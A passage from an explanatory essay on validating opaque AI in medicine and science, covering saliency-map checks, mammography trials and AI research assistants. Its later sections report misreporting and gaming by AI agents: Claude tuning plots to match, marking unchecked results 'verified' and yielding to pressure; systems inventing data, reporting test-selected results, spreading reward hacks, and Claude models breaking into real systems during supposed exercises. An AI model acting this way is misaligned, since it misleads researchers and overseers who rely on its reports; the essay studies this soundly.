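Researchers have since looked inside much larger models, including Evo 2, a network trained on DNA from all domains of life that Brixi, Durrant and colleagues presented in 2025. The team trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite Evo 2's internal numbers as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features matched the boundaries of protein-coding segments, and others matched viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The team identified these features by comparing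 them with existing annotations, not by running new laboratory experiments. These matches are good evidence that Evo 2 has learned some known biology. But a feature that matches no annotation might be a discovery or an artefact, and researchers cannot tell which from this comparison.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Saliency maps can look convincing even when they explain nothing about what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

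Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training.

Integrated gradients had a less obvious problem. After the team randomised several layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, although the pattern of positive and negative credits had disappeared. This is unsurprising because the formula multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels can stand out whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate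 one.

A method that fails these tests is not always faulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results on the weight test depend on the task. With images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. An ordinary photograph of a bird may be a poor test because a trained network and an edge detector should both mark the bird.

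Saliency methods have done worse on medical images. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reviews two studies of chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on pneumonia and pneumothorax and concluded that using them in medicine needs more scrutiny. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the humans. In the more recent *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 marked the correct slice, and none marked the core of the lesion.

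These comparisons measure whether a map finds the disease, which is not quite the same as explaining the model. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain, an accurate map should mark the drain, and a radiologist would score that map as wrong. *Mask of Truth* warns, from experiments on photographs of the eye, that a model may rely on the correct region but use the wrong feature in it, and a map marking that region could still be scored as right.

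Even an accurate saliency map may not help its users much. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave these maps the lowest average score of the explanations they tried. One objected that the map did not show whether the model was confident.

### Testing the explanation

An explanation is a hypothesis about the model and needs to be tested. The usual test is to change only the feature that supposedly matters and measure the output again. But as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a score may also drop because the edited image is unlike the images the network was trained on. DeGrave's random patches controlled for this by disturbing the X-ray in a similar way without moving a marker.

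Newer tools aim to make the edits more realistic. *RoentMod* presents a model that synthetically modifies chest X-rays so that researchers can identify and correct shortcuts in other models. But such a tool can learn shortcuts too. A generator trained on hospital images might add a chest drain when asked for a pneumothorax, because the two often occur together. Researchers therefore need a radiologist to check that each edit changed only what they intended.

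## Can a clinical trial replace an explanation?

In a clinical trial, researchers use a model on some patients and not on others, then compare what happens to the two groups. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge opaque models by careful testing of this kind, because it has long judged treatments that way. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that it did not.

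London concludes that where people know little about causes, a measured benefit is better evidence than a theory of why there should be one. Doctors' own judgement is also opaque, and harder to test than a model's. A hospital that rejects the more accurate model because nobody can explain it will therefore miss more disease and may gain nothing. London's position resembles computational reliabilism but is stricter, because it requires doctors to use a model only for tasks it has been tested on, and only after trials that compare it with existing care.

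### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow. One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

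COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret, which is a different problem from a deep network's complexity, but some of Rudin's objections apply to both. If each of a form's 130 inputs has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and nobody can see which errors matter. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it. Rudin also rejects explanations added afterwards, because one that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

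Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

London's view is weakest where a trial would be dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients at risk. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive standard care, and that the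 mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is true, but a readable model lets people notice the problem without first sending asthma patients home.

Rudin's argument is weaker for images. Most of the evidence for it comes from tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that designers can make vision networks somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. The older CAD software for mammograms was explainable, but it did not make radiologists more accurate.

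The two positions overlap. Rudin's rule would permit an opaque mammography model if no interpretable model matched it, and London objects only to giving up accuracy for an explanation. They disagree when the interpretable model is slightly less accurate. London would choose the more accurate one, but a doctor may catch more of a model's errors if she can follow how it works, so the less accurate model could still lead to better care. A trial in which doctors used each model could settle which leads to better care for a particular task.

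### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a procedure in which a commercial model, Transpara, first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious spots.

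Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one procedure or the other, and later excluded 19. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, breast density and even factors that nobody recorded. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the procedure must be responsible, even if nobody can explain the model.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that AI lowered cancer detection. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are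 cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
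| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of these were high-grade.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. The researchers had decided that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority"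 (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Counting interval cancers, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random groups of this size should have had similar numbers, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and others may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Later screening rounds could show how many of the extra cancers doctors had found early.

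### When radiologists choose their own cases

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists used equipment from five manufacturers. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists read it in the AI viewer. The software, Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing wrong in an examination that Vara rated highly suspicious, Vara prompted the radiologist to look again.

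Radiologists could choose a viewer for each examination after seeing whether it was tagged "normal". Some read the normal cases in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The control group therefore received more of the difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias", and they had to change their analysis plan.

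They adjusted for the radiologists involved and for whether the AI had tagged the case as normal, giving the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Suppose two radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 normal-tagged cases. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so each group counts as nine cases.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
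|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers detected and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It may well be right, since the result barely changed when the team also adjusted for age, breast density and other factors. But weighting can correct only for recorded factors. If radiologists switched viewers because an image looked suspicious, the control group would still contain too many cancers, and AI would look worse than it was. Other habits could bias the result in the opposite direction. When the team applied its method to a placebo comparison, in which AI could have had no effect, it found a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval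 ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

PRAIM had also not yet reported interval cancers. Much of its increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become invasive. Detection of this form rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. PRAIM is useful support for MASAI because it covers far more radiologists and machines, but alone it would be much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement.

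### Testing the model together with its users

Patients are affected by what people do with a model's scores, which a held-out test doesn't measure. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. A test on stored images would have counted the model's hits and misses, but it wouldn't have shown which ones radiologists would act on or correct.

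Researchers using stored mammograms also often can't tell whether a woman had cancer if only the AI flags her scan, because nobody recalled her for further tests at the time. In a trial, doctors can recall such women and find out.

A Google model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, shows how much conditions in a clinic can differ from those in a test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the model on 25,326 Thai images, all good enough to grade. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 Thai clinics using the system. Its designers had made it reject poor images to protect its accuracy. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's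 medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

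None of this contradicts the earlier accuracy figures, which left out images that nobody could grade. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, at almost the same specificity. The model worked well on real patients, but the study had no group screened without AI, so it could not show whether the system saved anyone's sight.

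### Doctors who get used to help

A model can also change how its users work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on only on certain days. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

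The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as a reassuring sign. Loss of skill is a plausible but unproven explanation for the Polish result.

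If using AI does make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, trials could overstate AI's benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI, and later in 30% with it and 22% without it. A trial run at this later point would show a benefit of eight percentage points, although detection would have risen by only two since before AI. Randomising patients does not prevent this if the same doctors treat both groups. Researchers would also need doctors who had never used the software, or records from before it was introduced.

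### One version, one population, one workflow

A trial's result is most reliable for the conditions in which the researchers ran it, so an average benefit across trials may not predict what happens at a particular hospital. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which similar colonoscopy systems raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. But when doctors at Zhou's own hospital in California tried one such system for three months, they found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used it and 41.8% when they didn't.

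MASAI has similar limits. According to an expert comment in Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening*, the trial collected no data on ethnicity, and its results may not apply to other technologies or to radiologists with different experience. The trial also compared AI-supported screening with double reading, so the effect could differ in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

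Trial results are harder to generalize for models than for most drugs because of domain shift, a change in the data a model receives. Mammograms vary with the machine that took them, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. An explanation of what a model relies on could help people predict which changes will matter, which a trial's average result cannot do. Even after a successful trial, hospitals still need to test the model locally and monitor it.

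### When the model changes

Manufacturers keep improving their software, sometimes during a study. Vara's makers updated the product ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying AI models three times. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the two versions were nearly equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

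In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will retrain and test each new version, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without applying again. It cannot use the plan to give the device a new medical purpose.

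In the European Union, an independent certifier called a notified body must approve changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. The EU's AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first one, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published non-binding principles for change control plans in 2023.

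Like a blind analysis, a change control plan fixes the test before anyone knows the result. But a manufacturer can often run that test on stored images, without a new trial. With version 2.1 of Transpara, the MASAI procedure would send a different set of mammograms to two radiologists, and that test could not show how the radiologists would respond.

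## How do AI research assistants differ from these models?

GN2 does the same job for every jet, so physicists can measure how often it is wrong. An AI research assistant might fit a regression to survey data one day and derive a formula in particle physics the next, so its record on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do another. Google DeepMind considers the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

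Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, measured how much AI agents' performance depends on the task. They ran agents built on three language models more than 25,000 times on problems from eight scientific domains. The best agents scored almost perfectly when they could follow a well-defined procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. On the broadest versions of harder problems, such as working out which ions are in a solution, none reached 60%. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but a scientist with a new question would still face the same reference-class problem, because they would have to decide which score applies, and often none does.

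A one-off result has no error rate, but people can sometimes check it directly. Anthropic (2026) describes how physicists worked out formulas by hand for interactions between small numbers of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then proved it in about 12 hours, and the formula agreed with two established relations. As with the knot theorem, people can accept the result without trusting the model, but most claims about patients, cells or societies have no such proof.

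An assistant can also change its task while working on it. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine-learning ideas from hypothesis to finished paper with little human help, and three failed. In one, the assistant was supposed to combine two published methods. When it hit time limits after 1% of the training, it switched to a simpler standard method and described this as more efficient. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the results graded by the papers' authors, who rejected both. The agents could do the engineering, but they drifted from their instructions and were slow to abandon dead ends.

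### Whoever picks the analysis can move the answer

Physicists decide how to use GN2's scores, and they can fix that decision before they look at the result. An AI research assistant makes many such decisions itself, often after seeing how they affect the answer.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how far this can move a conclusion. They gave agents real data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions stated a belief in one short paragraph and asked for a rigorous analysis. The agent then fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report. Twenty agents worked on each question from each side, producing 160 reports.

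On immigration, the average estimates from agents on the two sides differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same data. But the agents' gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times the human one, so their results looked far more certain. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, the two sides still differed by 0.008.

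An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. In a sample of 40 reports, 78% received a pass from a majority of human experts. The reviewers saw only a structured summary of each analysis, and the humans agreed only weakly, so a pass is modest evidence that an analysis was sound. Reports on both sides of the disagreement passed at similar rates, so review would not have removed it.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses and found a weaker effect of belief than Miao's study did. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Instructions to look for support had a large effect, with the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones. The studies probably differ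 partly because Miao's agents had to produce 100 results before choosing one, which gave a stated belief more opportunity to affect the result they chose.

Opposite headlines do not always mean contradictory results. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none, using the same health survey. Here are their estimates of the change in a depression score for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood:

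| Instruction | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The second interval contains the first estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect the link, so its result was not evidence against the link. A reader who saw only the two conclusions would miss this.

If scientists tried to prevent such steering by listing every choice in advance, the list would be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from Bertran's agents fell outside a fixed list of options, and one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

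### An output that makes its own case

When one of these models gives a physicist a score of 0.93, it gives no reason to believe that score. An AI research assistant also returns figures, citations and an explanation of why its result is right, all of which can persuade people whether or not the result is true.

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz ran into this problem in December 2025, according to his 2026 account, published by Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out every step of a calculation in particle theory while he gave only text instructions. The calculation was meant to correct a prediction about the spray of particles from colliding electrons and positrons, at a point where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz chose a problem he could have solved himself in an estimated three to five months, and with Claude it took two weeks and 110 drafts.

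Claude produced a 20-page draft in three days, and its plots soon matched expectations. Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In a later plot, Claude dropped a standard source of uncertainty for being too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Human physicists can be tempted to do milder versions of this, and they use blinding to guard against it.

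The worst error was in the formula the whole paper depended on. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural enough that Schwartz missed the error at first, and he needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part was wrong, Claude derived a correct version. Claude also wrote "verified" beside results it had not checked, and one of its verification documents contained coefficients that were not in the paper.

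Schwartz considers the finished paper a valuable contribution and thinks Claude made his work about ten times faster. But he caught the errors because he was an expert on this kind of calculation. Someone who needed the assistant because they could not do the physics would have had no good way to judge the polished draft.

Citations can mislead in the same way. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that each model invented between 10.2% and 98.4% of its references. The models could not search the web, so an assistant with a search tool may do better.

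A finished paper can also hide poor reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues examined step-by-step records of their agents' work. The agent ignored evidence it had gathered in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a contrary result in only 26%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used a language model to label the steps. Kevin Jablonka, one of the study's authors, told Science News that people typically cannot trust a scientific result unless they trust the process behind it (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). A reliabilist would accept a good track record instead, but a one-off result from an assistant doesn't have one.

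### Tests it may recognise and mistakes it may share

The "Flavours of Physics" contestants had to build a classifier to pick out the control events. An assistant may not need one, because it can read its instructions and file names and may already know the dataset. In Bertran's pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings of a well-known study instead of analysing the data. Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during supposedly simulated exercises, after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

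Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem when people rely on one assistant to catch another's errors. Suppose each of three assistants misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together.

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They caught many errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Using a different model probably helps more than using different software around the same model. In Ríos-García's analysis, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%.

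Shared habits can also narrow what scientists study. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a thousand proposed ideas can each be new compared with the published literature and still closely resemble one another. A check that scores one idea at a time cannot detect that resemblance.

Agents that work together can also spread faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that among coding agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, although Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

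### Invented data and selective reporting

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests to expose flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning task and produce a finished paper. They invented a task so that no language model could have seen it in training. A classifier had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

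To find out whether the systems would train on the test data, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. Even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would indicate a problem. In 20 runs each, neither system trained on the test data, but the wrong labels exposed another fault. In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or invented its own, and it reported an accuracy of 100% in three of them and 97.5% in a fourth. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither of those two papers mentioned it, and the papers from The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out too.

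The test for selective reporting examined how the systems choose which experiment to write up. A researcher should choose using the training data and a separate validation set, and use the test data only once, at the end. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues picked five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst score, and changed nothing else. They asked each system to choose ten times per project, with the true scores and with the reversed ones. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

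| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, true scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, true scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This inflates results more when the test set is smaller. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 80%, their errors are independent, and the system reports whichever scores highest. On average, the reported accuracy will be too high by about half a percentage point with 10,000 test examples, as in this study, and by nearly five points with 100. Selective reporting therefore inflates results more if the system also shrinks the test set without disclosing it.

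The experiments do not establish intent, although NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* presents the findings as misconduct and possible dishonesty. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of accuracy measures, and some of the systems' choices looked arbitrary. For example, when Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of runs. Both systems used models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

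### What the logs add

An assistant usually leaves more evidence of how it worked than GN2 does. The language model is opaque, but people can read the code it writes, and a log can record every analysis it tried. Miao and colleagues used such logs to find where the agents' beliefs had affected their analyses. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and each side then favoured results that suited its belief when it picked one to report. When two agents got almost the same negative estimate, one wrote that it was evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other blamed differences between countries and adjusted for them. Studies of human analysts rarely have a record this detailed.

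Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a reviewer. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a Gemini model to identify which ones did. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy improved most for test data leaking into training, from 45.5% to 80%. But the team inserted some faults by hand, including the leaks, and edited the logs to match, so naturally occurring faults may be harder to find.

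Even with the logs, the reviewer flagged 30% of the sound projects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers have a particular fault. At the measured rates, the reviewer would flag about 78 of those 100 and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than one in four flagged papers would have the fault. A journal could use the flags to decide which papers a person should examine, but not to reject papers automatically.

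Reviewers also need to get the logs in the first place. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate publications and coded what the developers of 24 working systems had released:

| Released or disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
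| Any method of checking that an idea was new | 9 | 38% |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and a trace is a record of what happened in a run. Without either, people can use the code to run the system again but may not be able to reproduce or inspect the run behind a published claim. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap.

The figures for code, seeds and traces are probably the most dependable, since a second coder agreed with the first on released materials in 90% of a sample. The two coders agreed in just 60% of cases on how systems selected results or checked novelty, though the second coder had read only abstracts. The team did not test whether the released code still runs, so fewer than 38% of the results may be reproducible.

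### Asking again and running again

Nobody can ask GN2 why it gave a jet a high score, but Schwartz could ask Claude whether it had honestly checked everything, and it often reported a fault. Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so he had to repeat the question until it found no more. If he pressed too hard, it eventually gave whatever answer he seemed to want. Its answers were more useful for deciding where to look than as evidence that a result was right. Specific requests worked better. When Schwartz named a standard cross-check, Claude could do it in about five minutes, whereas he thought a student new to it might need two weeks.

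Repeating an analysis is also cheap. Each one in Miao's study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 100 more would cost $168. If the conclusion changes from run to run, readers learn that it depends on choices the original report may not have mentioned. Runs that agree may still share an error. People can also use assistants to check other researchers' work. A Science report carried by the University of Kentucky (2026) describes a hackathon in which participants used AI to reproduce results from thousands of papers presented at a major machine-learning conference.

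However, a rerun may not use the same model. Mossel (2026) notes in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Scientists also rarely publish full transcripts or failed attempts, and outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a supposed discovery was already in it. A saved log remains useful after the model has changed.

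Fa and Culjak conclude that if an AI assistant can produce both an analysis and serious attempts to refute it with almost no effort, researchers have less of an excuse for reporting no such attempts. They used to have a fair excuse for not running another analysis that might undermine their claim, because it took time they could have spent on the next paper.

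## Do blind tests work on AI research assistants?

A one-off result from an AI research assistant has no error rate, but the assistant mostly produces code, which people can rerun on other data. If they know what those data contain and the assistant does not, they can measure how often the analysis is right.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for AI agents in particle physics. It combines blinding with injected signals, much as LIGO's physicists did when they tested their search.

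### Sealed worlds

The test has four steps:

1. The team gives an agent a task, such as measuring the mass of the Higgs boson. The agent receives one simulated dataset in the format of real collision data (the public world) and a standard simulation to compare it with.
2. The agent has up to 7.5 hours to write a program that does the whole analysis. It can look up published methods on the web.
3. The team freezes the program.
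4. The team runs it offline on between 10 and 40 other simulated datasets (the sealed worlds) and compares the results with the true values, which the agent has never had access to.

The true values change from one sealed world to the next. The Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV in one and 125 GeV in another, and some worlds contain no Higgs bosons. The team also either keeps the standard simulated detector or alters it in one of twelve ways, by shifting and blurring the measured momentum of the particles and changing how often the detector identifies them. A program that assumes the standard detector will then get the mass wrong. To correct for the change, a program has to use decays of the Z boson, whose mass is well known, as a control sample within the same world.

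Novák and colleagues wanted to catch three ways in which an analysis can look right without being right:

- **Recall.** Any language model can state that the real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV. An agent that reports this number without measuring anything will be right about the real world and wrong in most of the sealed ones.
- **Overfitting.** An agent can adjust its analysis until it works on the public world. Those adjustments will bias the results wherever the true values or the detector are different.
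- **Luck.** A guess can land on the truth in one world, and a sound analysis can miss it because of a random fluctuation.

A faulty analysis can beat a sound one by luck, and only using more worlds protects against this. The team compared seven kinds of faulty analysis with a sound one in a simplified simulation. With one world, a faulty analysis could beat the sound one up to 35% of the time. This fell to about 3% at most with ten worlds and to less than 0.5% with twenty.

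### Scoring the answer and its uncertainty

In each world, the program's result earns a penalty relative to an analysis that experts wrote for the same task:

Δ = ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1).

Here σ is the uncertainty the program reports, σ_ref is the uncertainty of the expert analysis, and z is the pull. The first part rewards precision, and the second grows quickly when the result differs from the true value by more than the reported uncertainty.

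Suppose an agent's program reports a mass of 125.0 ± 0.5 GeV, the truth is 124.0, and the expert uncertainty is also 0.5. The pull is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2, so the penalty is ln 1 + ½(4 − 1), or 1.5. Here is what happens if the program reports the same mass with other uncertainties:

| Reported mass (GeV) | Pull | Precision part | Pull part | Penalty |
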